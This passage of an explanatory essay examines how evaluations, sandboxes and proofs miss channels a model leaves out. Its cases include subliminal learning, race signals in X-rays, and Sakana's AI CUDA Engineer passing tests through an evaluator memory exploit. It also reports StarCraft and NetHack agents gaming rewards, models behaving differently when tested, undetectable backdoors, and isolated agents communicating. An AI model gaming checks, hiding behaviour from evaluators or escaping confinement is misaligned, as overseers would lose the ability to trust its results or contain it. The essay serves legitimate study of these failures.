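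Researchers trained sets of models that differed only in arbitrary details such as the random seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices. The models in each set had equivalent scores on held-out data. The researchers then gave them stress tests, which each probe for a particular weakness. A stress test might compare a model's accuracy on different groups of people, use data from a different instrument, or alter a single example to see whether the answer changes when it shouldn't. In every application they examined, including medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records, models with equivalent scores behaved differently on the stress tests.

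If the training data reward a shortcut, all the models should learn it. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. When only some of the models have a fault, the data did not determine whether a model would learn it, and the result was left to chance. Retraining with new seeds is therefore a useful check, but the models might all learn the same shortcut, and someone still has to think of a stress test that would separate the models.

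*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) trained models to classify strings of parentheses. A model could learn to check whether the parentheses nest properly, as in "(())", or only whether there are equal numbers of opening and closing ones. A separate test set contained only strings like "())(", which have equal numbers but don't nest, so a model that had learned nesting would score 100% and a model that counted would score 0%. In the notation above, *U* is whether counting and nesting give the same answer. The test was easy to build because the researchers already had both rules in mind.

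*Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) applies this point to statistics in medical imaging, where researchers often claim that a new model beats an old one. A model's score varies with the random seed, and simulations that include this variation show that such claims need more evidence than the usual calculation suggests.

### Watching and intervening

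In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), the computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels. Questions of association are about what can be inferred from an observation, such as what a symptom indicates about a disease. Questions of intervention are about what would happen if someone took an action, such as taking an aspirin. Counterfactual questions are about what would have happened if events had gone differently. Answering a question at one level requires information from that level or a higher one.

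Bareinboim and colleagues published the causal hierarchy theorem in 2022. As *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) restates it, the causal models in which the facts at a lower level determine all the facts at a higher level form a set of measure zero. Such models exist, but the probability of picking one at random is zero.

This theorem implies that observations nearly always leave some questions about interventions open, though not necessarily all of them. It also assumes that the investigator has no other knowledge. If *U* drifts for reasons unrelated to the rest of the test, and someone recorded it, comparing results at different values of *U* is as good as an experiment.

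An evaluator who chooses *X* is already intervening, but only on *X*. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, show with a small example why this may not be enough. An AI system chooses between two treatments, and it knows exactly how each one works out for its usual patients. The outcome also depends on the patient's blood pressure and on a hidden *U*, which has five equally likely values and stands for things like fitness and attitudes to health. The example includes two causal models that the AI system might be using. Their formulas give these rates of good outcomes:

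| | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Usual patients, according to either model | 40% | 60% |
| Patients whose blood pressure a second drug has fixed, according to model A | 20% | 80% |
| The same patients, according to model B | 80% | 40% |

The two models also agree on how often each outcome occurs with each blood pressure. Nobody could tell from the usual patients which model the system was using, even with unlimited data on both treatments. But if doctors used the system for patients on the second drug, it would choose treatment 1 under model A and treatment 0 under model B.

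The data still limit how much worse treatment 1 can be than treatment 0 for the new patients under whatever model the system uses. The gap can be at most 40 percentage points, whereas without any data it could be as large as 100. Bellot and colleagues derive the exact condition for ruling out a choice completely. Roughly, this is easier if the new situation was already common among the usual cases. In the example, only two in five of the usual patients had the blood pressure that the second drug produces, which is too few to rule out a choice.

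Good results that hold up under enough changes can also support a positive conclusion about what is inside a system. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that any agent that can robustly solve a decision task must have learned a causal model of the process that generates its data, whatever its architecture or training. *General agents contain world models* (2025) describes this robustness as adapting to a sufficiently large set of shifts in the data. It also proves that an agent can be optimal for immediate results without having learned how its actions change its environment.

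This is encouraging for outcome-based evaluation, since the evaluator can infer something about the inside of a system from its outcomes. But the conclusion depends on the range of shifts, and she can count only the shifts she knows about. The theorem also concerns what the agent has learned about its task, not the routes its information takes. An agent could cope with every shift and have an excellent causal model that includes a variable unknown to the evaluator.

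### Formal limits on black-box tests

A black-box test is one in which the evaluator sees only inputs and outputs. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, asks how badly such tests can mislead when a hidden condition is rare in testing but common in use. Let *ε* be the probability that the condition holds in a given test and *δ* the probability that it holds in a given use. *L* now stands for how much worse the system does when the condition holds, on a scale from 0 to 1. The evaluator runs *m* random tests and estimates the risk in use, without knowing whether the system is safe or has the hidden fault. In the worse of those two cases, her average error is at least

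(*δ* × *L* / 4) × (1 − *ε*)^*m*

Suppose the condition holds in one test in 1,000 but in half of all uses, and a system that responds to it always fails when it holds. The true failure rate in use is 50% if the system responds to the condition and zero if it doesn't. The formula gives a minimum error of 11 percentage points after 100 tests and less than 0.1 percentage points after 5,000. Srivastava calculates that the evaluator needs 2,996 tests for a 95% chance of encountering the condition at least once.

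Choosing each test based on earlier answers doesn't improve the odds in the worst case, where the dangerous inputs are scattered so evenly that every test has the same small chance of hitting one. Srivastava constructed these cases to be as hard as possible, and they don't show that ordinary trained models behave this way. But the result understates the problem for an unmodelled channel, because Srivastava's hidden condition is a feature of the input, so a lucky test can hit it. If *U* is a property of the room and never changes during testing, *ε* is zero, and the minimum error in the example stays at 12.5 points however many tests are run.

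*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) considers systems whose behaviour depends on signs that they are being tested. Such a system may respond to these signs for a purpose, or it may be fragile and have learned habits that suit the test. Santos-Grueiro argues that, in either case, tests can't distinguish between hypotheses about the system that predict the same observations in testing. To demonstrate this, Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, to comply perfectly when the prompt openly indicated a test. Its behaviour changed when the prompt only implied one. This single constructed example shows that such systems are possible, but not how common they are. Santos-Grueiro adds that behavioural tests remain useful for finding faults.

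The problem can also be deliberate. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) reports that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who trains a model can give it a secret trigger that no practical test will detect.

Black-box tests can be very effective when the fault depends only on inputs that the evaluator controls. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained models to predict how stroke patients would fare from 25 facts about each patient. They then made 24 copies with planted flaws, such as a known risk factor lowering the predicted risk, or the model underestimating the risk for one group of patients. GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, audited the models, but could only submit invented patients and read the predictions. It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. A simple script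 that Liu and Yang wrote for the purpose found all 24 flaws. When they also let GPT-6 Astra see the internal numbers of two unflawed neural networks, its descriptions of the networks were hardly any more accurate.

GPT-6 Astra also reported many problems that Liu and Yang had not planted. Of 1,089 reports they could check, 60% failed the check, mostly because the problem was real but very small. Every planted flaw depended on the 25 inputs. If a model had instead given wrong predictions only on a different type of computer, submitting more patients to it on the same machine would not have exposed the flaw.

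The study itself nearly had an unmodelled channel. When Liu and Yang reviewed their set-up before the first run, they found that the tool's error messages revealed the layer of code that added the flaw. They fixed this, and when they later checked the tool calls, they found no attempt to look inside the tool. If they had missed the leak, GPT-6 Astra could have found flaws by reading error messages, and a score of 69 out of 72 would have looked just as impressive.

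### Do only the results matter?

Someone might reply that the mechanism doesn't matter as long as the system does its job. A hospital wants accurate predictions, and most of its staff don't know how the scanner works either. D'Amour and colleagues describe the ordinary held-out test as a sort of contract about average performance on future data from the same source. If that is all anyone needs, the test is enough.

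The reply is stronger if the evaluator runs her tests in a random sample of the situations where people will use the system. *U* then varies in testing as it does in use, and nobody has to name it. If the system passes 1,000 such tests, its failure rate in use is probably below 0.3%, because a system with a higher rate would pass all 1,000 less than 5% of the time. This calculation works for any mechanism, including one nobody understands, and it is a strong argument for field trials.

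A score on outcomes covers only the conditions the evaluator sampled, so a new chip or scanner requires either a new trial or some knowledge of what the system depends on. The score also provides no evidence about properties other than performance, such as whether data can leave the machine.

A low average failure rate can also hide a high one for a few people. Srivastava gives the example of a self-driving car whose developers have rarely tested it in snow. Suppose it fails whenever there is snow on the road, and that 0.2% of all trips are snowy. It would have a fair chance of passing 100 randomly chosen trips, and even its true failure rate would look low. But a customer in the mountains might drive in snow every day, and the car would fail each time.

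## Do today's trained AI systems rely on signals their evaluators did not consider?

Researchers have found trained AI systems using signals that their evaluators had not considered. Four cases are reasonably well documented. In three of them the signal was in the data, and in the fourth it was a flaw in the test software. The cases differ in how well they show that a system depends on the signal rather than merely having access to it.

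### A preference hidden in lists of numbers

Developers often train one language model (the student) on text generated by another (the teacher). In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that the student can pick up an unwanted trait from the teacher even when developers delete any text that shows it. They called this effect subliminal learning and found it even with models such as OpenAI's GPT-4o.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment on smaller models. They told the teacher that it loved a certain animal, then asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They filtered out every reply that contained anything except numbers and separators, and trained the student on 10,000 of the remaining replies without showing it the instruction about the animal. They asked the student about its favourite animal in 50 wordings, 100 times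 each. In one version of the experiment, the student mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training and in 50.4% afterwards.

The filter let no words about animals through, but it was a mistake to assume that a list of numbers can't carry information about animals. According to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), Cloud and colleagues also found the effect with computer code and written-out reasoning.

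Researchers only partly understand the mechanism. The teacher's preference for wolves seems to slightly change which numbers it generates. The student is trained to generate the same numbers, and if the two models are built alike, the easiest way to do this may also make the student favour wolves. Consistent with this, *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that the effect depends on the few places in the lists where teachers with different traits would have continued differently, and that it mostly disappears if the student doesn't learn from those places.

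Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested whether the order of the numbers matters. They counted how often the teacher began its replies with each number, then filled new lists with random draws at those frequencies. In three small models from the Pythia family, the scrambled lists still transmitted 40 to 92% of the preference. In four OLMo models, they transmitted only 5 to 36%. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites earlier work in which shuffling the numbers destroyed the signal. So in some models, much of the signal is that certain numbers come up too often. An evaluator who had lists from a neutral teacher for comparison could see this in a bar chart, but the chart wouldn't show that the difference had anything to do with wolves.

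The effect is also quite fragile. Nief and colleagues trained their students with LoRA, a common and cheap method that leaves a model's original weights alone and adds a small trainable correction. A setting called the rank controls how complex the correction can be. The wolf preference was absent at rank 2, strongest at rank 32 and nearly gone at rank 512. It also depended on the system prompt, a standing instruction such as "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud", which the model sees before each conversation. These are the percentages of answers that mentioned wolves at rank 32:

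| System prompt in training | Tested with the Qwen prompt | Tested with no prompt | Tested with a ChatGPT prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 50.4% | 12.9% | 19.9% |
| None | 2.3% | 16.0% | 18.8% |
| ChatGPT | 0.7% | 13.0% | 95.7% |

The student in the bottom row almost always mentions wolves under one prompt and almost never under the Qwen prompt. Someone who tested it only with the Qwen prompt would conclude that the training hadn't made it mention wolves, and asking more questions under that prompt wouldn't change that conclusion. In the notation of the previous section, the prompt is *U*.

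Nief and colleagues also found that the effect disappeared when they retrained all the model's weights, and they concluded that it is a by-product of LoRA. I think that conclusion is too strong, because Tang and colleagues got the effect with full retraining, although in a model about one-fortieth the size.

Researchers also disagree about whether the teacher and student must start as the same model. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models whose weights had started from different random values, and *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* argues that a shared start is necessary. Tang and colleagues ran thousands of pairings and compared each student with control students trained on numbers from a teacher with no added preference. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of students beat every control, and the median gain among those was 35.3 percentage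 points. When the models had different starting weights and had seen their original training data in a different order, 19% beat every control, with a median gain of 0.8 points. Transfer can therefore occur without a shared start. It is usually tiny, but the largest gain in that group was 61.1 points.

Filtering text may be even less useful for a newer training method, in which the student writes the text and the teacher supplies its probabilities for each next word. Tang and colleagues removed animal words from the text, but the student still learned the animal preference, partly because the teacher gave animal words a higher probability even where they did not appear in the text. When they also excluded the names of ten animals, in 43 variant spellings, from the training signal, the transfer fell sharply but did not stop.

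In all these experiments the researchers knew what to ask the student about because they had planted the preference. A developer wouldn't know this, and she might miss the student's trait even if she knew the teacher's, because *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a student sometimes picks up a related trait more strongly than the teacher's own.

### Race in medical images

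By 2021, several studies had found that AI systems for reading medical images worked less well for some racial groups. This was puzzling, because radiologists know of no reliable sign of race in an X-ray. Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021), in *Reading Race*, tested whether a model could find one. (The study is better known as Gichoya and colleagues, 2022, after its journal version.)

Banerjee and colleagues trained standard image classifiers to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images alone. They scored the models by AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen Black patient than to a randomly chosen patient of another race. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. On chest X-rays, the models scored 0.95 to 0.99. They still scored 0.96 to 0.98 on X-rays from a different hospital system, so the signal can't be a quirk of one hospital.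 Models for other images scored 0.91 for hands, 0.92 for necks and 0.84 for mammograms.

The obvious explanation is that the models were inferring race from something else that differs between groups on average. Banerjee and colleagues checked several candidates by predicting race from each one without the image:

| Information used to predict race | AUC |
|---|---|
| Body mass index | 0.52 and 0.55 in two analyses |
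| Breast density | 0.54 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 |
| Diagnosed diseases | 0.57 and 0.61 in two datasets |

None of these comes close to 0.95. Removing information about bone density from the X-rays barely affected the models' performance. The models could still predict race from cropped, blurred and noisy images, and their predictions did not depend on any single part of the body or level of detail.

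None of the listed experiments holds the scanner and its settings fixed. If hospitals tend to X-ray groups of patients differently, for example by using portable machines more often for one group, the way an image was taken could reveal something about race. Testing in another hospital wouldn't rule this out if both hospitals followed the same practices. Banerjee and colleagues therefore showed that the signal exists, but not what it consists of.

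They also didn't establish that diagnostic systems use the racial signal. In their closest experiment, they took a model trained to detect disease in chest X-rays, froze it, replaced its last layer and trained only the new layer to predict race, which gave an AUC of 0.86. So a model can carry information about race that nobody trained it to find. But the original last layer, which made the diagnoses, might have ignored that information. To find out, someone would have to change the racial signal in an image without changing the signs of disease, which is difficult when nobody knows what the racial signal is.

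### Fragment length in an Alzheimer's test

Pleiades is a model of DNA built by the company Prima Mente. One of its uses is detecting Alzheimer's disease from fragments of DNA that dying cells release into the blood. Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* describes an attempt to find out how it does this. Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models.

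Pleiades reads each DNA fragment as a string of symbols, so the fragment's length is available to it without being supplied separately. Everyone involved had expected the signal to be methylation, a pattern of chemical marks on DNA that earlier research had linked to Alzheimer's. For that reason, they had kept only fragments from regions where methylation differs between relevant types of cell.

Goodfire first found that a fragment's methylation and length were both easy to recover from the model's internal numbers, but as with race in X-rays, this only showed that the information was there. Goodfire then used a sparse autoencoder to break those numbers down into simpler components and estimated how much each component contributed to the diagnosis. Nine components accounted for most of the model's performance, and all nine tracked fragment length.

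Next, Goodfire built much simpler classifiers that each used only specified kinds of information. It trained them on 81 people, about half of whom had Alzheimer's, and tested them on 25 people from a separate study:

| Information used | AUC | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Estimated mix of cell types | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
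| All three | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

With only 25 people, the intervals are so wide that fragment length might be a good predictor or barely better than chance, and the data don't clearly show that it beats methylation. The classifier that combined all three did no better than chance on Parkinson's disease (0.51), which is mild evidence that it wasn't just detecting general brain damage.

Goodfire acknowledges that fragment length might reflect how people collected the data rather than the disease. For example, if staff had stored the patients' blood longer than the healthy volunteers', the patients' DNA might have broken up more. The second study used separately collected samples, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

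The simple classifiers can't show what Pleiades relies on, because they are different models. The evidence for what it relies on comes from the nine components and is an estimate. A more direct test would trim all the fragments to the same length and measure how much worse Pleiades does. Trimming would also remove some methylation, so the experiment would need a control that loses the same amount of methylation but still has fragments of varying lengths.

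This is the most encouraging of the four cases because the researchers found the signal by looking inside the model, before anything had gone wrong. They could recognise it because cancer researchers already use fragment length, and it was one of the properties Goodfire checked for. An unfamiliar signal would have been harder to spot among the components.

### A flaw in the test program

In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced a system that writes faster programs for graphics chips, which do most of the computing for modern AI. Language models proposed new versions of a program, a test checked whether each version gave correct results and measured its speed, and the best versions became the starting point for the next round. This is artificial evolution again, with a language model making the changes. Sakana claimed that some programs ran 10 to 100 times faster than the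 equivalents in PyTorch, a standard software library.

Some of the programs written by Sakana AI's "AI CUDA Engineer" were fast because they hadn't passed a real check for correctness. According to the newsletter Import AI (2025), a Twitter user who examined the programs noticed the problem. In a correction quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, Sakana said the system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" that sometimes let it avoid this check, as well as ways around some of the benchmark's tasks. Sakana apologised, strengthened the test program and promised a revised paper.

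The evaluators had assumed that any program their test accepted had computed the right answer. They could not tell from the score that this assumption was wrong, because the test meant to catch wrong answers had been bypassed.

In September 2025, Lange, Sun and colleagues published the revised work as *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*. They ran an improved system on 200 tasks from the same benchmark and got an average speedup of 3.13 times, which fell to 1.49 when they excluded the tasks with known flaws. These figures come from a new run, so they don't measure how inflated the February scores were, but they show how much a few bad tasks can matter. Some programs in the new run appeared to be 50 to 120 times faster because they exploited a loophole.

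The loopholes were fairly mundane. In some tasks the correct outputs were so small that rounding errors could be larger than the outputs themselves, so a program could skip part of the work and still be close enough to pass. In others the outputs hardly changed when the inputs did. Each task also used only one size and shape of input, so a program could pass without working on any other. Lange and colleagues wrote a new benchmark that varies the inputs and measures speed in several ways. They also had language models read each program and predict whether it was correct. These predictions were right 73 to 82% of the time, depending on the type of error.

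Sakana had published its roughly 30,000 programs, so outsiders could check them. A later team wanted to compare its own results with Sakana's but couldn't rely on Sakana's scores. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) explains that the team reviewed the code of the fastest supposedly correct program for each of 59 problems. If a program gamed the test, the team rejected it and reviewed the next fastest.

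### How such cases come to light

In each of these cases, someone examined more than the score. *AI Finds A Way*, by Dharna and colleagues, contains many similar stories. It presents 26 anecdotes about the work of more than 100 researchers. Sixteen of the anecdotes are new accounts from the scientists involved.

Researchers sometimes discover this by watching the system. A group training AI agents to fight small battles in the game StarCraft II saw the rewards rising and thought training was going well. When they watched the battles, they found that the agents had learned to run out of the area where the training program controlled them. The game's built-in AI, which was quite good, then took over and won.

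At other times the result itself is suspicious. In the dungeon game NetHack, an agent had to find a character called the Oracle several levels down. It succeeded 40% of the time, while earlier methods had mostly failed. Recordings of its games showed that it never left the first level. It ate a mould that causes hallucinations, which make monsters look like random other characters, and waited until one looked like the Oracle. This counted as success because the scoring program checked only what was on the screen.

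A model's output can also include details that people cannot see in its input. Chu and colleagues studied a model that turned aerial photographs into maps and then back into photographs. Black dots on a white roof in one photograph appeared as plain grey on the map, but the dots were back in the reconstructed photograph. The model had stored them in the map as a pattern too faint for people to see.

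Researchers can also detect a channel without finding out what it is. In one experiment, a program was meant to push two simulated robots fairly, but it had an incentive to favour one of them. It began pushing the other much harder, so it evidently had some way of telling them apart. The researchers suspected that the robots had come to move differently, but never found the full explanation.

These stories can't tell us how common such reliance is. Dharna and colleagues chose them because they were surprising, and nobody knows how many ordinary training runs took place for each one. That makes the problem look more common than it is. But the collection includes only systems that did something a person eventually noticed, so it leaves out any model that gets plausible scores by using the wrong signal and never does anything strange.

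To estimate how often AI systems rely on signals their evaluators did not consider, someone has to check every run in a defined set. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* describes a study of this kind, covering thousands of attempts by three leading models to improve code. The agents saw only a quick measure of success, while the researchers also had a set of realistic tasks for checking whether the code had improved. The resulting rate applies only to those models and tasks, and it includes only reliance that makes the code worse on the realistic tasks.

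### Data, software and hardware

The type of channel affects what an evaluator should change to find it, and whether a copy of the system on another machine would still rely on it.

| Location of the channel | Examples | After copying to another machine | A useful change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Number lists, X-rays, DNA fragments | Still there, wherever the data contain the same trace | Remove or alter the trace |
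| Software | Sakana's test program | Still there if the same software is running | Use a test program written independently |
| Physical substrate | Thompson's circuit, the evolved radio | May weaken or disappear | Change the hardware or its surroundings |

A scanner is hardware, but its quirks reach a diagnostic model as pixels, so for the model they are a data channel. Moving the model to another computer won't affect them. Subliminal learning differs slightly because the data matter only during training. Afterwards the preference is part of the student's weights and moves with them.

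None of the four cases involves a deployed AI model relying on a physical effect in the hardware it runs on. Dharna and colleagues use an older example, the evolved radio, to illustrate that kind of reliance. The lack of a newer example is weak evidence that it doesn't happen, since none of these researchers was looking for one. But there are reasons to expect it to be rare. Digital chips suppress small physical effects by design, and developers usually train a large model on many chips and run it on many others, so training would seldom reward a trick that worked on only one chip. Thompson had hoped to get the same protection by evolving his circuits on ten chips at once.

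That protection is weaker for a system whose score is a physical measurement. Sakana's system, for example, rewards programs for running quickly on a real chip. The programs are supposed to suit the chip, so some dependence on hardware is intended. But Lange and colleagues point out that for very small programs, delays in the computer's main processor can account for most of the measured time. A search for shorter times could then exploit those delays without making the program itself faster.

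## What can a sandbox guarantee when its model leaves channels out?

An evaluator who doesn't know which channels a system uses can try to close them all. A *sandbox* is an isolated environment for running a program or an AI system safely. It may be a computer with no network connection, or a set of restrictions that stops a program from reading other people's files. If the sandbox works, the system can affect things outside it only through the results that the operators choose to take out.

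Calling a system isolated means claiming that every channel is closed. But engineers build a sandbox by closing the channels they know about, so the claim also covers any channels they missed. In August 2026 METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported that supposedly isolated AI agents had communicated with one another during an evaluation.

### The confinement problem

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered a customer who runs someone else's program on private data. A modern example is a tax program. The customer wants the program to return its results to him and pass nothing to anyone else, including its author. Lampson called the problem of preventing such leaks the confinement problem.

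He pointed out that a leak is harder to notice than a wrong answer. The customer has the incorrect results as evidence of a miscalculation, but usually has no sign that the program has leaked.

Lampson sorted the possible leaks into three kinds. Storage channels are places, such as files, where the program can write and someone else can later read. Legitimate channels are outputs that the program has to produce anyway, such as a bill for its use, which could carry extra information. *Covert channels* are routes that nobody intended to carry information at all, such as the program's effect on how busy the computer is. (Security researchers now usually count hidden uses of storage as covert channels too.)

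The simplest remedy is to forbid the program to call any other program, but Lampson thought this quite impractical, because even harmless-looking requests to the operating system can leak information. He proposed a trusted operating system that ensures everything the program puts into a channel follows the customer's instructions. For example, if the customer works out the bill in advance, the program can't use the bill to send a message.

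The designers of such an operating system have to find and block every channel. Lampson doubted that there was a rigorous way to find them all in a system of even moderate complexity. He gave six examples, all he could think of, and treated them as a complete list for the sake of argument. He also suggested an easier option, limiting how much information a covert channel can carry, but designers can do this only for channels they have found.

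Steven Lipner replied in 1975. According to lecture notes from Purdue University, he thought designers could close storage and legitimate channels with little overhead, but that closing covert channels would slow the computer down unreasonably. One idea was to give each program a clock that advances only with its own activity, so that it can't detect delays caused by other programs. Lipner wasn't sure this could work, because users can also tell time by means outside the system, such as a wristwatch, which the computer's designers can't do much about.

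### Noninterference

Lampson's argument was informal. *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) defined noninterference precisely enough for proofs. One group of users is *noninterfering* with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group sees.

They modelled a computer as a machine that is always in some state. Each command from a user moves it to a new state, and an output function specifies what each user sees in each state. Suppose there are two users, Alice and Bob. Let *w* be a sequence of commands, each labelled with the user who gave it, and let *w*′ be the same sequence with Alice's commands deleted. If *o*(*w*) is what Bob sees after *w*, then Alice does not interfere with Bob if

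*o*(*w*) = *o*(*w*′) for every possible sequence *w*

This is an intervention on paper. It removes everything Alice did, keeps everything Bob did and checks whether Bob's view changes. A proof covers every sequence of actions, whatever its length, which testing cannot do.

Suppose Alice and Bob each have a private notepad on the computer, and the only command is to write a number on one's own notepad. In *w*, Alice writes 5, Bob writes 2 and Alice writes 9. In *w*′, Bob just writes 2. His screen shows only his own notepad, so he sees a 2 in both cases. The same is true of any other sequence, because Alice's commands never change Bob's notepad. But suppose the computer also responds to Bob a little more slowly when Alice has been using it:

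| | After *w* | After *w*′ |
|---|---|---|
| Number on Bob's screen | 2 | 2 |
| Time the computer took to respond to Bob | 3 milliseconds | 2 milliseconds |

Alice does not interfere with Bob if *o* includes only the number, but she does if it also includes the response time. The computer is the same in both cases, and the proof about the number is still valid. Checking the proof again would not reveal the omission, because the first model leaves out response times.

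Goguen and Meseguer assumed that the output function contains all the information the system gives its users. They acknowledged that users can presumably get information in other ways, but did not try to describe those ways. In the notation used earlier for test scores, a proof of noninterference can cover every input *X* but not a condition *U* that the model leaves out.

### What the seL4 proofs assume

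seL4 is a kernel, the core part of an operating system, which controls how other programs use memory and hardware. Researchers have proved that its code does what its specification requires, using software to check every step of the proof. They also proved a version of noninterference for the kernel's 8,830 lines of C code. As *seL4 from General Purpose to Proof Information Flow Enforcement* explains, that proof leaves out the fine-grained timing of the hardware, which is usual for such results.

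The project publishes a list of what its proofs take for granted, seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*. These are some of the main items:

| Subject | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Hardware | It works as the formal model predicts, nobody has tampered with it, and it stays within its operating conditions |
| Assembly code | About 340 lines of low-level code, in the version for ARM processors, are correct |
| Boot code | About 1,200 lines have loaded the kernel correctly and put it into the right starting state |
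| Other devices | Any device that can write directly to memory is either absent or well behaved |
| Information channels | The hardware model includes every relevant channel |

The project writes of the last assumption, "We know this not to be the case." The proof is still valid, but its conclusion that secrets don't leak "holds only for the channels visible in the model", which exclude timing channels.

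The list makes the kernel much easier to trust, because an engineer can check a few specific things instead of thousands of lines of code. For example, she can read 340 lines of assembly code or find out which devices have direct access to memory. The last assumption makes the list complete, but she can't check it in the same way because it doesn't name any channels.

Only the proof of confidentiality needs the last assumption. The proof that the kernel follows its specification doesn't need it, and neither does the proof of integrity, which concerns whether programs can change data without permission. Confidentiality is harder to guarantee because it depends on everything that another program or person could observe. A sandbox may therefore protect better against tampering than against leaks.

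The model left out timing because the standard interface between hardware and software specifies what each instruction does, but not how long it takes. Programs that share a processor also share components that make it faster, such as caches, which hold recently used data. One program's activity can therefore affect another's speed, even if the two share no memory.

Sison (2026), in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification*, describes the attempt to add timing to the proofs. Ge and colleagues had worked out that each shared component must either be divided between programs or be reset to a standard state when the processor switches programs, and that the next program must not start until a fixed time. In 2019 Ge found that the x86 and Arm processors she examined had no way to reset many of these components, so some timing channels could not be closed.

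The researchers needed different hardware, and with ETH Zürich they now have a processor based on the open RISC-V design that provides the missing features. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (2023) expressed the requirements mathematically, in a form that fits the earlier proofs. The full proof for seL4 was still in progress in 2026.

Sison reports that the new hardware features make verification feasible where software substitutes did not. One substitute would have required an accurate model of how every cache decides what to discard. Nobody needs that model if the hardware can clear the cache. The fixed starting time has a similar advantage because it hides every shorter delay, whatever the cause, but the designers need a reliable figure for the longest possible delay. The finished proof would also cover only timing effects that pass through the processor's internal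 state, which excludes heat, for example.

### Proofs and the world outside the model

On 5 October 1960 an American early-warning station in Greenland reported a large group of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The people who assessed the threat doubted the report, partly because the Soviet leader, Khrushchev, was in New York. The moon had risen and was reflecting the station's radar signals, an effect the designers had not predicted.

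Smith (1985), in *The Limits of Correctness*, uses this case to argue that proofs about programs guarantee less than people think. A proof of correctness shows that a program agrees with its specification. Both rely on the same model of the world, so they can agree even if that model omits the moon. Smith suggests calling this agreement "relative consistency" instead of correctness.

A specification can also fail to express what its author wanted. Smith imagines a program that must find two numbers whose product is *C*. It always returns 1 and *C*, which satisfies the specification but is useless. seL4 has a milder version of this problem. Sison writes that the researchers have proved something slightly different from what a developer would expect from reading the kernel's manual.

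Smith still thought proofs were useful. Engineers have to state their model explicitly to write one, and doing so reveals many mistakes. The seL4 list is a good example. But a proof does not compare the model with the world, and Smith argued that nobody had a theory of how to do that. He thought a proof could at best add to experience with the program in real use.

### The dispute over guaranteed safety for AI

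Some researchers hope to extend proofs from kernels to the effects of AI systems on the world. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose combining a world model, which describes how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification, which defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier, which produces a proof, or a limit on the probability of harm, relative to the model. They argue that testing alone can't provide enough assurance because it relies on future inputs resembling past ones. They compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but the rate fell below 0.4% per decade after engineers developed better theory.

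Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro had argued for a more ambitious approach in *Provably Safe Systems: The Only Path to Controllable AGI* (2023). According to Dalrymple and colleagues, this approach would use world models that are themselves proved consistent with the basic laws of physics.

The definition by Dalrymple and colleagues requires the world model to cover all potential future effects that are relevant to the safety specification. A system that meets this requirement can't cause harm through an unmodelled channel. The dispute is mostly about whether anyone can meet the requirement.

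Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that nobody will do so soon for the most worrying threats. His example is the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars. Engineers used a verification tool to guarantee that it had no internal flaws of certain kinds, but they did not prove that the rover would land safely. In one analysis of Mars missions, software accounted for about 20% of the risk of failure, so perfect software would still have left about 80% of that risk.

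Dickson also doubts that anyone can collect enough data to start a precise simulation of the world, or confirm that a particular machine matches the one in the proof. Thompson's tone discriminator supports both doubts, since no simulation reproduced it and it did worse on a nominally identical chip. However, the evolutionary process that produced the circuit did not select for ease of modeling. Engineers who want a proof can choose designs that suppress physical effects that are hard to model, as the seL4 researchers did with their new processor.

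Dalrymple and colleagues allow the model to be inexact. Where engineers can't predict how a person will behave, the model can include a set of possible behaviours, and the verifier must show that the system is safe under each of them. Engineers could treat physics the same way, for example by allowing a gate to take anywhere between 1 and 5 nanoseconds to respond. This would cover unknown causes of delay as well as known ones, provided the delay stays in that range. It would not cover a signal passing between two gates that the model treats as unconnected.

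They also propose allowing for the possibility that the model is wrong. If it is wrong with probability at most *ε* at each step, and someone has proved that the system is safe in the model for *n* steps, then it should be safe in the real world with probability at least

(1 − *ε*)^*n*

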